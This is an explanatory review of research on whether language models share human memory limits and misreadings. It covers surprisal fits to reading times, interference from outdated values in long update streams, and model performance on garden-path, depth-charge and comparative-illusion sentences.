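Theories in which limited memory causes misreadings can predict a language model's errors only if the model's memory is limited in a similar way. The evidence seems contradictory. In reading experiments and standard memory tests, models behave as though they forget almost nothing. But when a value changes repeatedly in a long text, they often report an old value instead of the latest one.

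### How researchers fit surprisal to reading times

Surprisal theory predicts that people slow down on improbable words, so testing it requires a probability for every word in a text. Psychologists used to estimate these probabilities by asking people to complete fragments such as "I purchased a". This works for likely words like "banana", but hardly anyone would answer "cassowary". Oh and Linzen (2026) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that researchers would need many millions of participants to compare two such rare words. Researchers can instead get a probability for any word from a language model.

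Researchers then fit two regressions to people's reading times, which they measure by tracking eye movements or by having people press a key to see each word. One regression uses only simple predictors, such as a word's length and frequency, and the other adds surprisal. The more surprisal improves the prediction, the more closely the language model's probabilities match readers' expectations:

gain = (log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal) / number of words

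For some years, language models that predicted text better also fit human reading times better. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the reverse, including one by Oh and Schuler in which the fit worsened beyond a certain model size. Oh and Linzen reproduced both results with models of many sizes and amounts of training. As the models became better at predicting text, the fit improved, peaked, and then declined, both for key-press times on stories and articles and for eye-tracking times on newspaper editorials.

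### Why better models fit worse

Oh and Linzen attribute the decline partly to knowledge. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a language model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers don't know the answer or have forgotten it. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. In one analysis, language models gave proper names much lower surprisal than reading times implied, and the mismatch was worse for larger models.

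The other part of their explanation is memory for the text itself. Most current models are transformers, networks built around attention, and their record of earlier words does not fade with time. When a passage is repeated, these models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

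Only the second explanation concerns the kind of memory that theories of comprehension describe, and there are other possible explanations. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) points to simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Adding these statistics to the regression helps more as language models improve, which suggests that the models' own probabilities reflect them less well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) finds that larger models predict reading times that are too short for names and too long for function words such as "the". A worsening fit is therefore weak evidence about memory. Experiments that restrict a model's memory without changing its knowledge are more informative.

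### Restricting what a model can look back at

In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) deleted all but the last few words of the preceding text in a sentence before computing the probability of the next word. They tested 40 language models at seven context lengths and compared the results with English and Japanese eye-tracking data. For the largest GPT-2 model, the gain in fit per word rose by about a third, from 0.0056 with the whole sentence so far to 0.0074 with only the preceding word. Larger models benefited more from the restriction. The smallest English models fitted about equally well either way, while every Japanese model fitted better with the shorter context.

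People remember more than one word of a sentence, so this result doesn't measure their memory. A one-word context may fit well because it makes the model rely on word-pair frequencies, which seem to influence reading directly.

*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found a more complicated pattern over a wider range of GPT-2 context lengths. Below 20 tokens, GPT-2 fitted reading times better with shorter contexts, but the fit improved again when the context became long. Part of the improvement with long contexts came from GPT-2 representing which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Readers apparently forget recent wording quickly but keep track of who and what a text is about.

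Milder restrictions on memory have given mixed results. Two groups improved predictions of reading times by biasing a model's attention towards recent words. However, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found that a human-like fleeting memory helped a transformer learn language but made it worse at predicting reading times.

In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) limited the number of retrievals rather than the length of the context. Lewis and Vasishth's theory allows a person one or two retrievals per word. The smallest GPT-2 performs 144, one for each attention head, while Timkey and Linzen's network has a single head and performs one.

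They tested it for agreement attraction, in which a nearby noun makes a wrong verb form seem acceptable. For example, people read "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than in the same sentence with "cabinet", as if they sometimes retrieved "cabinets" as the subject. Meaning can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022), people memorised a verb and then judged whether it could continue a fragment. They were more likely to accept "cuts" after "The drawer with the knife really" than after "The drawer with the handle really", although drawers don't cut.

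For the network, Timkey and Linzen calculated how much of its attention to the two nouns went to the true subject:

subject's share = attention to subject / (attention to subject + attention to other noun)

The subject's share fell when the other noun matched the verb in number or meaning, as cue-based retrieval predicts, but the sizes of the effects were less like those in people. When neither noun fitted the verb, people correctly rejected the sentence 75 to 90 per cent of the time, while the subject's share was only 53 to 56 per cent. Surprisal from ordinary GPT-2 also showed both kinds of attraction, even though that model has all 144 attention heads. Attention can evidently produce interference, but it doesn't have to be limited to one retrieval per word for the effect to go in the same direction as in people.

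### Agreement errors and garden paths

Work that Oh and Linzen review found that agreement attraction is much rarer in ordinary transformers than in people. They suggest that many simultaneous retrievals protect a model from confusing one noun with another. Evidence from center-embedded sentences also suggests that models don't share human memory limits. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat did the eating, but language models' probabilities don't predict the extra time people spend on the main verb of such sentences.

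Even when transformers do show attraction, retrieval may not be the cause. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) raises the possibility that models learned it from agreement errors in their training text. If so, a model could reproduce a human memory error without having the memory limit that causes it in people.

Surprisal from language models also underestimates how much garden-path sentences slow people down. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that it predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown. Oh and Linzen suggest that memory may explain this too, since a model may be able to represent several structures at once where a person commits to one.

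In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), Yoshida, Isono and colleagues showed that the gap can shrink without any new memory limit. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 model predicted one word after "remained", the word that rules out the first reading.

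| Example | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 15% | 73% |

The training carried over from one kind of garden path to another. When Yoshida and colleagues trained with only sentences of the first type, the predicted slowdown for the second type rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds. The fit to reading times for ordinary text also improved. However, the training worsened prediction of the words in ordinary text and lowered the score on a test of grammar from 82 to 80 per cent.

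The model could look back at every earlier word before and after this training, so its earlier failure did not necessarily come from having too good a memory. The same method worked poorly on object relative clauses such as "The reporter that the senator attacked". It recovered at most 22 per cent of people's extra reading time at the verb, and it usually made the fit to ordinary reading worse. DLT explains that extra time by the distance between "attacked" and "the reporter", which would not slow a reader with immediate access to every earlier word. The result is what one would expect if distance affects people but not transformers, though one training method and 24 pairs of sentences are weak evidence for this explanation.

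### Memory tests for people and models

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested memory directly rather than inferring it from reading times. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, they gave 50 people and nine language models the same ten memory tasks, which included repeating digits, recalling stories and answering questions about a map they could no longer see. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were close to perfect on all ten. People repeated 6.88 digits on average, for example, while every model repeated sequences of up to 20 without error. Asking the models to imitate a person with a limited memory did not reliably bring their scores closer to people's.

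A hard limit worked better, bringing the models' scores closer to people's, especially on short-term tasks such as digit span. Each model read the material, stored summaries of it in at most four labelled entries, and then answered from those entries alone. The number four came from a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in mind.

Wang and colleagues then looked at which digits people and models got wrong. When people made a mistake, they still gave the right number of digits 55 per cent of the time. Models instructed to imitate a limited memory did so 87 per cent of the time, often changing just one or two digits in the middle. Models with only four entries tended to cut the sequence short, for example giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. People's errors came in runs. After one wrong digit, they got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, compared with 56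 per cent for the imitating models and 94 per cent for those with four entries.

These differences appeared in models that the experimenters had made forgetful because the models otherwise made too few errors. They show that two readers can forget roughly the same amount but lose different things. A model with an artificial, human-sized memory might therefore misread as many sentences as people do, but different ones.

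One of the ten tasks required keeping track of where people lived as some of them moved between cities. Models did well on this too, but they do much worse on a similar task with many more changes.

### Finding the latest value in a stream of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard psychological test in which people learn a series of answers to the same cue and have to recall the latest. Their version for language models has three parts:

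1. An instruction lists the categories to track, such as visual art, tools and landforms.
2. A stream of updates gives each category one value after another. Landform might be "moraine", then "plain", "valley" and "dune", with updates to other categories in between.
3. A question asks for the current value of each category. The right answer for landform is "dune", because it came last.

The main experiment used 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 values. The question names the category and the answer is always its last value, so the difficulty is in avoiding the outdated values, of which there are more than 18,000 in the longest version. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older information disrupts memory for newer information. Retroactive interference is the reverse.

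Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, dropping by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. With 400 values per category, nearly all the medium-sized models scored zero, although the largest models still did relatively well. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually the value just before the latest one. As updates increased, wrong answers came from further back, and with the most updates, models also gave values that had never appeared.

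More updates make a longer text, so to rule out length as the explanation, Wang and Sun also held it constant and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two, but less than 5 per cent of the time when it had to report all 46. Longer values also reduced accuracy, which fell below 40 per cent for every model when each value was ten words strung together.

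Telling a model to forget the earlier values of a category barely helped, with a gain of under ten percentage points at 100 updates. Errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun had more success when they inserted a made-up question and answer partway through the stream, so that the earlier updates seemed to belong to a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45.

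Reasoning before answering helped little. In three of four comparisons, the version of a model that reasoned did no better than the version that did not. Models could state correctly that the answer was at the end of the text and still give an outdated value.

Wang and Sun contrast this decline with people's performance, which levels off after a certain number of updates, apparently because people detach old values from a cue when they learn a new one. They base that claim on earlier experiments on working memory. Someone who can repeat only seven digits probably couldn't report the latest values of 46 categories, so the comparison is more convincing about the shape of the decline than about whether people or models remember more.

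### Old values disrupt new ones

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same streams of text to measure interference in both directions. They gave each of 46 categories up to 300 values and asked for either the first value or the latest. Because the text was identical, any difference in accuracy had to come from the question.

Averaged over 39 models, accuracy on the first value was 96 per cent with 50 values per category, 73 per cent with 100, and 25 per cent with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 per cent with three values per category to 3 per cent with 300. If that decline were exactly log-linear, accuracy would fall by about 14 points each time the number of values doubled.

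To compare the two directions, Chattaraj and Raj gave each model two scores based on the area under its accuracy curves, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest ones. The average gap was 69.5 points, a very large effect (d = 1.73, the average gap divided by its standard deviation across models).

People usually show the opposite pattern, in which new information disrupts memory of old information more than old disrupts new. Chattaraj and Raj take this result from the psychological literature and did not test people. The result also depends on the procedure, and extensive practice on the first material can reverse it. It is therefore safer to conclude that models strongly favour early values in this task than that interference in models is generally the opposite of interference in people.

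The errors differed too. When the question asked for the latest value, 56 per cent of errors were other values from the same category, and in 43 per cent the model gave no value. When it asked for the first, failures to give a value were slightly more common than wrong values. Invented values accounted for less than 1 per cent of errors in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's report that models increasingly invented values under heavy interference.

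More than 97 per cent of the errors came with no sign of uncertainty. This figure seems to include answers that left out a category, which a user might notice. Wrong values, which made up about half of all errors, are more serious. An outdated value is plausible and appears in the text, so a user who checks the document for it will find it.

Models' ability to recall first values correlated only weakly with their ability to recall the latest values (r = 0.21). Model size accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in scores for first values but only 6 per cent for latest values. Wang and Sun had found that larger models resisted interference from old values better. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that their sample hid this effect because it included more models that use only part of their network at a time, whose total size overstates their capacity. Context window size made no difference in either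 study.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the highest score for first values, at 186, and one of the lowest for latest values, at 22. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170, so a strong preference for early values is not inevitable in a transformer. Some individual results look unreliable, such as one small Llama model's reported accuracy of 0 per cent after three values and 76 per cent after 300. The newest models compared were GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 family. Developers have released stronger models since, so the accuracy figures may no longer be typical.

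*Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that storing a model's parameters at lower precision, a common way to save computer memory, makes proactive interference worse. The text in the context window stays the same, so the additional errors must come from how the model processes it. *MINTEval* (2026) extends the task to more natural material, with questions about both the current and earlier versions of articles that have been edited many times.

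### Storing a word and selecting it

A language model can have a near-perfect digit span and still fail to retrieve the latest value, because keeping every word is different from picking out the right one. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) explains that every earlier entry takes part in each attention calculation, and that standard attention has no separate way to exclude outdated entries.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the latest value of a category 20 times as much attention as each outdated value. With two outdated values, the latest gets 20/22 of the attention, or 91 per cent. With 299, it gets 20/319, or 6 per cent. The model still has all the values, and the latest still gets more attention than any other, but the outdated values together get far more. Real models combine many attention heads and layers and can often do better than this, but the calculation shows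 how a model can answer wrongly even when it has kept all the information.

This also explains why repeating a text is so much easier for a model. To continue a passage it has seen before, the model can look for where the last few words occurred earlier, and usually only one place matches. In the stream of updates, the word "landform" comes before every value of that category, and only position distinguishes the last value from the others. In terms of cue-based retrieval, the cue usually matches one item when the model repeats a text and up to 400 when it has to find the last value.

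Sentences fall between these extremes. The sentence about the drawer and the knife has two nouns that could be the subject, and word order and grammar help distinguish them. Transformers rarely make errors with so few competitors. The failures on updates come from dozens or hundreds of nearly identical competitors.

It is less clear why early values win. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early words gain influence because words can attend only backwards, so all later words can attend to the early ones, but they did not check this by examining the models' attention. If the problem is a failure to suppress old values, marking them as outdated should help. Xie built a component that does this and got 97 per cent accuracy at a depth of ten updates, against less than 18 per cent for other methods, but only in a tiny model with 793,000 parameters.

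### Which theories keep their premise

Decay is the premise with the least support in language models. They recall the first value in a long stream more easily than the latest, but the first would be the hardest to recall if their record of the text faded with time. For a transformer with the whole text in its window, this undermines the premise of lossy-context surprisal, and also that of DLT to the extent that DLT attributes the effect of distance to fading memory.

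The resource-rational theory requires a scarce resource that a reader can use well or badly. Models' difficulty with many similar values suggests that attention is such a resource. The theory also requires models to direct their attention to the words that would help most, and the experiments don't show whether they do.

The central premise of cue-based retrieval, that similar items compete, still holds for language models, but the theory's usual form wrongly predicts which competitors interfere most. In Lewis and Vasishth's model, recent items are more active, so recent competitors should interfere more than older ones. In the update tests, older values interfered more. Anyone applying the theory to language models should therefore drop decay and measure the effect of position separately, for instance by placing the same competing noun before the correct one in some texts and after it in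 others.

Noisy-channel inference does not depend on forgetting, so these results do not count against it. It may matter more than memory for single sentences. When a model has every word of a sentence available and only two or three nouns to choose from, memory limits give little reason to expect a misreading, so if the model does misread the sentence, plausibility is the more likely cause.

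## Comprehension questions on sentences that mislead people

If limited memory causes misreadings, models should answer worst on sentences that strain memory, but if plausibility causes them, models should answer worst when a likely but wrong reading is available. Comprehension questions can distinguish these explanations because people and models can answer the same ones, whereas models have no reading times to compare.

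### Three reasons to misread a garden path

*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested three explanations for why people misread "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers may fail to undo their first analysis of the syntax. They may connect the man with the deer because men hunt deer. Or they may look for something the man could be hunting, because hunting needs a quarry and the sentence doesn't name one.

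Each explanation suggests a change that should reduce the errors. Swapping the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") removes the misleading syntax. Replacing the deer with a child makes the misreading implausible. Using a verb such as "wash" removes the need for an object, because "while the boy washed" already means that he washed himself. The experimenters used 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunt" and 24 with verbs like "wash" or "roll", which also needs no object. They took just over half of the sets from Christianson and colleagues and wrote the rest.

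People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, with a short blank between words, and could not go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. Each person read only one test sentence, so nobody could improve with practice. They answered simple questions ("Did the deer run into the woods?") correctly 95.4 per cent of the time, but critical ones ("Did the man hunt the deer?") only 37.0 per cent. The results gave some support to all three explanations, and plausibility had a larger effect than syntax.

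Each prompt contained a few worked examples, followed by the whole sentence and the question. Accuracy is the average probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest accuracy on the critical questions, at 78 per cent, followed by Google's Gemma-2 27B at 74. The table shows the accuracy of four OpenAI models in per cent. "Plausible" describes the misreading, not the sentence, so a model that relies on plausibility scores low in the plausible rows.

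| Type of sentence | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunt", plausible, garden path | 9 | 33 | 14 | 68 |
| "Hunt", plausible, clauses swapped | 16 | 47 | 34 | 44 |
| "Hunt", implausible, garden path | 62 | 85 | 57 | 89 |
| "Hunt", implausible, clauses swapped | 83 | 96 | 88 | 92 |
| "Wash", garden path | 22 | 68 | 44 | 92 |
| "Wash", clauses swapped | 83 | 94 | 93 | 99 |

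Plausibility greatly affected all four models' scores. GPT-4 scored 53 points higher on garden-path sentences when the man was unlikely to hunt the creature, and o1-preview scored 21 points higher. Models of all sizes also resembled people in which types of sentence they got wrong most often, and larger models were more like people in which individual sentences they got wrong.

### When "yes" is a reasonable answer

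The scoring counts "yes" as wrong, but "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" doesn't rule out that the man was hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues concede that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". People and models had to choose between yes and no, so someone who understood the grammar perfectly could choose yes as the better guess.

Swapping the clauses removes the misleading syntax, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", yet people answered the question about this sentence correctly only 19.1 per cent of the time, against 13.3 per cent for the garden path. In the original experiments by Christianson and colleagues, people rejected the inference that the man hunted the deer about half the time when the clauses were in this order. The question therefore measures people's willingness to make that inference more than their failure to parse the sentence.

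The effect of syntax was reversed for o1-preview, which scored 68 per cent on the plausible garden paths and 44 per cent on the same sentences with the clauses swapped. A lingering misanalysis cannot explain the lower score, because the swapped sentences contain no garden path. According to the table, these plausible swapped sentences account for about half of o1-preview's shortfall from a perfect score.

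Verbs like "wash" are a fairer test, because "yes" is wrong under any reasonable reading of the sentence. GPT-4 scored 83 per cent when the clauses were in the unambiguous order and 22 per cent on the garden paths. That difference of about 60 points is close to the 53 points Christianson and colleagues found when they tested people on sentences about Anna dressing the baby. GPT-4 could evidently interpret such verbs correctly but still misinterpreted the garden paths, which meets the definition of substitution. For o1-preview the difference was only about 8 points, so the stronger model made this kind of error much less often.

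Amouyal and colleagues used a paraphrasing test instead of yes-or-no questions. They asked models to split each sentence into two simple ones, such as "The man hunted" and "The deer ran into the woods", and counted an error if a model put the deer in the same sentence as the hunting. Nearly all models were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the clauses were swapped. Every model did worse on the garden-path sentences, but the drop was smaller when the misreading was implausible.

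Models that answer yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" about the swapped version therefore seldom write that he hunted it, which supports the view that many of those yes answers are inferences. The test is easier in that order, though, because a model can split the sentence at the word "while" without understanding it. Errors on the garden-path sentences are more informative, because a model that writes "The man hunted the deer" has added a statement that the grammar rules out.

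The two tests agreed moderately well about which sentences were hard. When a sentence that a model paraphrased correctly was compared with one that it paraphrased wrongly, the model was more confident of the right answer to the question about the first sentence 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

The experimenters also had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the sentences, and sorted the pictures by hand. DALL-E 3 drew the boy washing the dog for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", but not when the clauses were swapped. The pattern across sentence types resembled the one from the comprehension questions. The pictures are weak evidence about the "hunt" sentences, because an illustrator asked to draw a hunter and a running deer might reasonably show the hunter chasing the deer.

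### Seven kinds of difficult sentence

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the method to seven structures and 31 models. Four of the structures are garden paths. The others are double center-embedding, pairs of similar nouns that interfere with each other in memory, and depth-charge sentences, which combine several negations with a surprising claim. Each difficult sentence had an easier version. For example, "The chef hired last month worked overtime" became "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime".

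The table gives percentage accuracy on the difficult sentences, with the models' accuracy on the easier partners in brackets. Reasoning cannot be turned off entirely in OpenAI's reasoning models, so their figures come from the low-effort setting.

| Difficult sentence | Question and scored answer | People | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13.3 | 49 (37) | 32 (27) |
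| The complex houses married soldiers | Are there complex houses? No | 18.5 | 66 (89) | 45 (80) |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 29.7 | 56 (76) | 45 (53) |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | Did the chef hire someone? No | 41.7 | 95 (100) | 65 (98) |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28.0 | 64 (100) | 83 (94) |
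| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32.3 | 98 (95) | 98 (95) |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 36.9 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |

People found all the structures hard, averaging 25.8 per cent on the garden paths and 32.4 per cent on the other three. GPT-5 averaged 46.8 per cent on the garden paths and 93.7 per cent on the others.

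The last two rows suggest that human memory limits are poor predictors of a strong model's errors. Dependency Locality Theory predicts that the nested sentence about the man, the teacher and the student is very hard, and cue-based retrieval predicts confusion between the banker and the barber. Both predictions fit people, but o3 and GPT-5 made almost no errors. Smaller models had trouble with nesting. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, scored 33 per cent on the nested sentences and 83 per cent on their easier counterparts.

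The test conditions exaggerate the models' advantage over people. People read at two words a second and could not look back, which makes a doubly nested sentence nearly impossible to untangle, while the models had access to the full text. Some of the sentences with competing nouns were also long, such as one in which the banker climbs a mountain "just outside of town before it snowed". The comparison is with people reading under time pressure, which is very different from how someone would read a contract to check it.

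### How much of the contrast comes from the questions

The scoring problem with "Did the man hunt the deer?" affects the main contrast between garden paths and the other sentences. GPT-5 scored only 27 per cent on the easier partners of those sentences. It also scored only 53 per cent on sentences like "The policeman saw that the lights were off", where the answer counted as correct for "Did the policeman see the lights?" is no. A person could see that the lights were off by looking at the lamps, so "yes" is also a reasonable answer here.

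Comparing scores on misleading sentences with scores on their easier partners gives a better estimate of how much the misleading structure lowers accuracy. GPT-5 averaged 64.5 per cent on the partners of the garden paths, about 18 points higher than on the garden paths themselves. For the other three structures, it averaged 96.3 per cent on the partners, about 3 points higher than on the misleading sentences. GPT-5 scored 47 points lower on garden paths than on the other structures, but the gap between their partners, which contain no garden paths, was already 32 points.

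o3 does not show this contrast. Its score drops by about 9 points on garden paths and about 11 on the other structures, with depth-charge sentences causing almost all of the second drop. GPT-5 clearly misreads some garden paths, since it scores 33 points lower on sentences about the hired chef than on their easier partners, which leave no doubt that the chef did not do the hiring. But the evidence that garden paths are a special weakness of strong models is much weaker than the raw scores suggest.

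A bias towards "yes" could also distort the scores, because "no" is scored as correct on every garden-path question and "yes" on depth-charge sentences. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to answer yes to such questions. The smallest Llama model scored between 29 and 35 per cent on all the garden paths and their partners, and 80 per cent on depth-charge sentences, where it scored higher than o3. A model that answered yes about seven times in ten, regardless of the sentence, would get similar scores. GPT-5 does not have this general bias, since it correctly answered no to every question about the barber.

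### Storing a reading and discarding it

Amouyal and colleagues offer a hypothesis for future work that would explain the contrast. Nested clauses and competing nouns strain working memory, which language models have plenty of. A garden-path sentence takes little memory to read, but the reader has to discard a wrong interpretation, and models may be bad at that. The hypothesis fits the finding that models asked for the latest value in a long stream of updates often report an outdated one.

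*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) found direct evidence that the discarded reading stays in a model's context. When a model reaches "the deer" in the hunting sentence, it internally represents those words as the object of "hunted". The next word, "ran", shows that this was wrong, but a standard transformer cannot go back and change what it computed for earlier words. It can still use the old representation when it processes later words.

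Ding followed a garden-path sentence with the start of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured how strongly the model then expected the baby to be the object. Across 22 open models, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of that reading, compared with control sentences matched for punctuation and verb. The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really was the verb's object.

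To find the source of the effect, Ding replaced the model's internal representation of "the deer" with the one it computes when a comma follows "hunted", which makes the deer a subject from the start. This removed nearly all of the effect in the two largest models tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the representation of "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. Similarly, after the correction in "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", the odds of the outdated day against the correct one were 2 to 10 times higher than after a control text in eight of nine models.

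So models do keep a reading that the sentence has ruled out, but it is unclear whether this causes their wrong answers. The models in Ding's study also answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma. But the sentences that left the strongest trace of the old reading did not produce the most wrong answers. Across ten models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. On this evidence, how strongly a model keeps the old reading does not predict which questions it will get wrong.

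### What reasoning tokens change

At the high-effort setting, GPT-5's overall accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Its accuracy rose by 29 to 55 points on each kind of garden path and changed by no more than a point on each of the other structures. Of those other structures, only depth-charge sentences left it much room to improve. Most of the contrast between garden paths and other structures therefore appears only when GPT-5 does little reasoning.

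With more reasoning, GPT-5 improved from 65 to 94 per cent on sentences like the one about the hired chef. It had already scored 98 per cent on their easier partners at low effort, so it could interpret the question, and the gain most likely came from working out the sentence structure. On the hunting sentences it improved from 32 to 87 per cent, far above the 27 per cent it had scored on their easier partners. Better parsing alone would not produce that result, so the extra reasoning probably also led GPT-5 to treat the question as asking what the sentence strictly states.

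Other models gained less, and some of the small ones got worse. Reasoning raised the average score of o3 by 8 points and Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B by 18, but lowered the smallest Qwen model's by 26. With reasoning, Qwen-3 1.7B gained 35 points on nested sentences and 38 on competing nouns, but lost between 9 and 20 points on three of the four kinds of garden path. In the earlier study, asking models to reason step by step had made no significant difference. Users therefore cannot assume that more reasoning will correct a misreading, especially with a small model.

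GPT-5 is the newest closed model in the two studies, neither of which tested closed models from Anthropic or Google. Ding's results date from October 2026 but come from open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The exact percentages for GPT-5 are probably a poor guide to how the best current systems would score.

### Ranking the structures by difficulty

If models and people find the same structures hard, we could use human results to decide where to look for a model's errors, even if the model makes fewer of them. Amouyal and colleagues ranked the seven structures by accuracy for people and for each model, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Larger open models generally had rankings closer to the human one. The highest correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

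The formula for n items, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The difficulty ranking for o4-mini differs from the human ranking in the order of two pairs of adjacent structures. Garden paths like the one about the policeman were slightly harder for o4-mini than depth-charge sentences, and garden paths like the one about the chef were harder than competing nouns. Both orders were reversed for people. Four structures are each one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/336, or 0.93.

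With only seven structures to rank, this agreement is less impressive than it looks. A random ordering would agree this well about once in 300 attempts, but the figure is the best of 31 models. If each model had ranked the structures at random and independently, the chance of at least one agreeing this well would be about one in ten. The human order is also uncertain. People scored 28.0 per cent on depth-charge sentences and 29.7 per cent on the garden paths about the policeman, a difference well within the margin of error for 400 answers each.

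The same method gives GPT-5 a correlation of about 0.7. The sentences about the chef were harder for GPT-5 than depth-charge sentences, nested clauses and competing nouns, but they were the easiest of all for people. A stronger model can therefore match the human ranking less closely than a weaker one.

### Depth-charge sentences

The psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich described the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" in 1979, and fewer than a tenth of their participants interpreted it correctly. "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban every missile, however small. By the same pattern, the head-injury sentence literally means that we should ignore every head injury, however trivial. Nearly everyone takes it to mean that we shouldn't ignore any head injury, which is what a sensible speaker would have wanted to say.

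Two of the theories easily explain this. On the good-enough view, people don't bother to work through the negations in "no", "too trivial" and "ignored", so they settle for the sensible message. On the noisy-channel view, readers judge that the speaker probably made a slip. Both theories predict that the plausible reading will prevail, as it did for people, who answered 28 per cent of such questions correctly.

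Scores varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent, close to people, and GPT-5 scored 83 per cent. The easier version of the sentence, "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", makes an equally absurd claim with fewer negations, and o3 answered every question about such sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64 per cent only when the absurd claim contained several negations, so neither implausibility nor complexity seems to have been enough by itself to cause the errors.

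Older models behaved differently from both people and current systems. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) compared the surprisal of depth-charge sentences with that of a plainly odd one, "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored", in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the surprisal of the last word, only RoBERTa and GPT-3 rated the depth-charge sentence as more acceptable, as people do. But the models weren't reading literally either. When the experimenters added "not" after "too trivial to", all four rated the versions that made no sense as more acceptable.

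Zhang and colleagues found the models easier to fool with a grammatical illusion, "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". "Ever" needs a negative word in the right structural position, and "no villager" is in the wrong one. In all four models, "ever" had lower surprisal with this misplaced "no" than with no negative word at all. Cue-based retrieval would predict this for a reader who searches for a negative word and finds one in the wrong clause. However, some other misplaced negatives that do not fool people, such as "never", also lowered the surprisal of "ever".

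### Comparative illusions

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but it doesn't make sense because it compares a number of people with one person. *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans* (Cong and Rayz, 2025) compares a proper comparative ("More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did") with a strong illusion that ends in "the Americans did" and a weak one that ends in "the American did".

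GPT-4o-mini rated the acceptability of the three types at 5.6, 5.5 and 5.1 out of 7. People in an earlier study rated them at roughly 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The order was the same, but the model's ratings spanned only 0.5 points, compared with about 2 for people. The model did rate plainly bad sentences much lower, at 3.1.

Cong and Rayz then asked 24 people and GPT-4o-mini "Who made fewer sandwiches?" and let them choose between "Americans", "the Americans", "the American" and "none of the above". After the strong illusion, people chose "the Americans" 91 per cent of the time and the model chose it 89 per cent of the time. After the weak illusion, people chose "the American" 93 per cent of the time and the model chose it 75 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone chose "none of the above". Cong and Rayz concluded that the people and the model both used good-enough processing, because they picked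 the phrase they had just read. They reasoned that someone who rationally repaired the sentence would have chosen "Americans".

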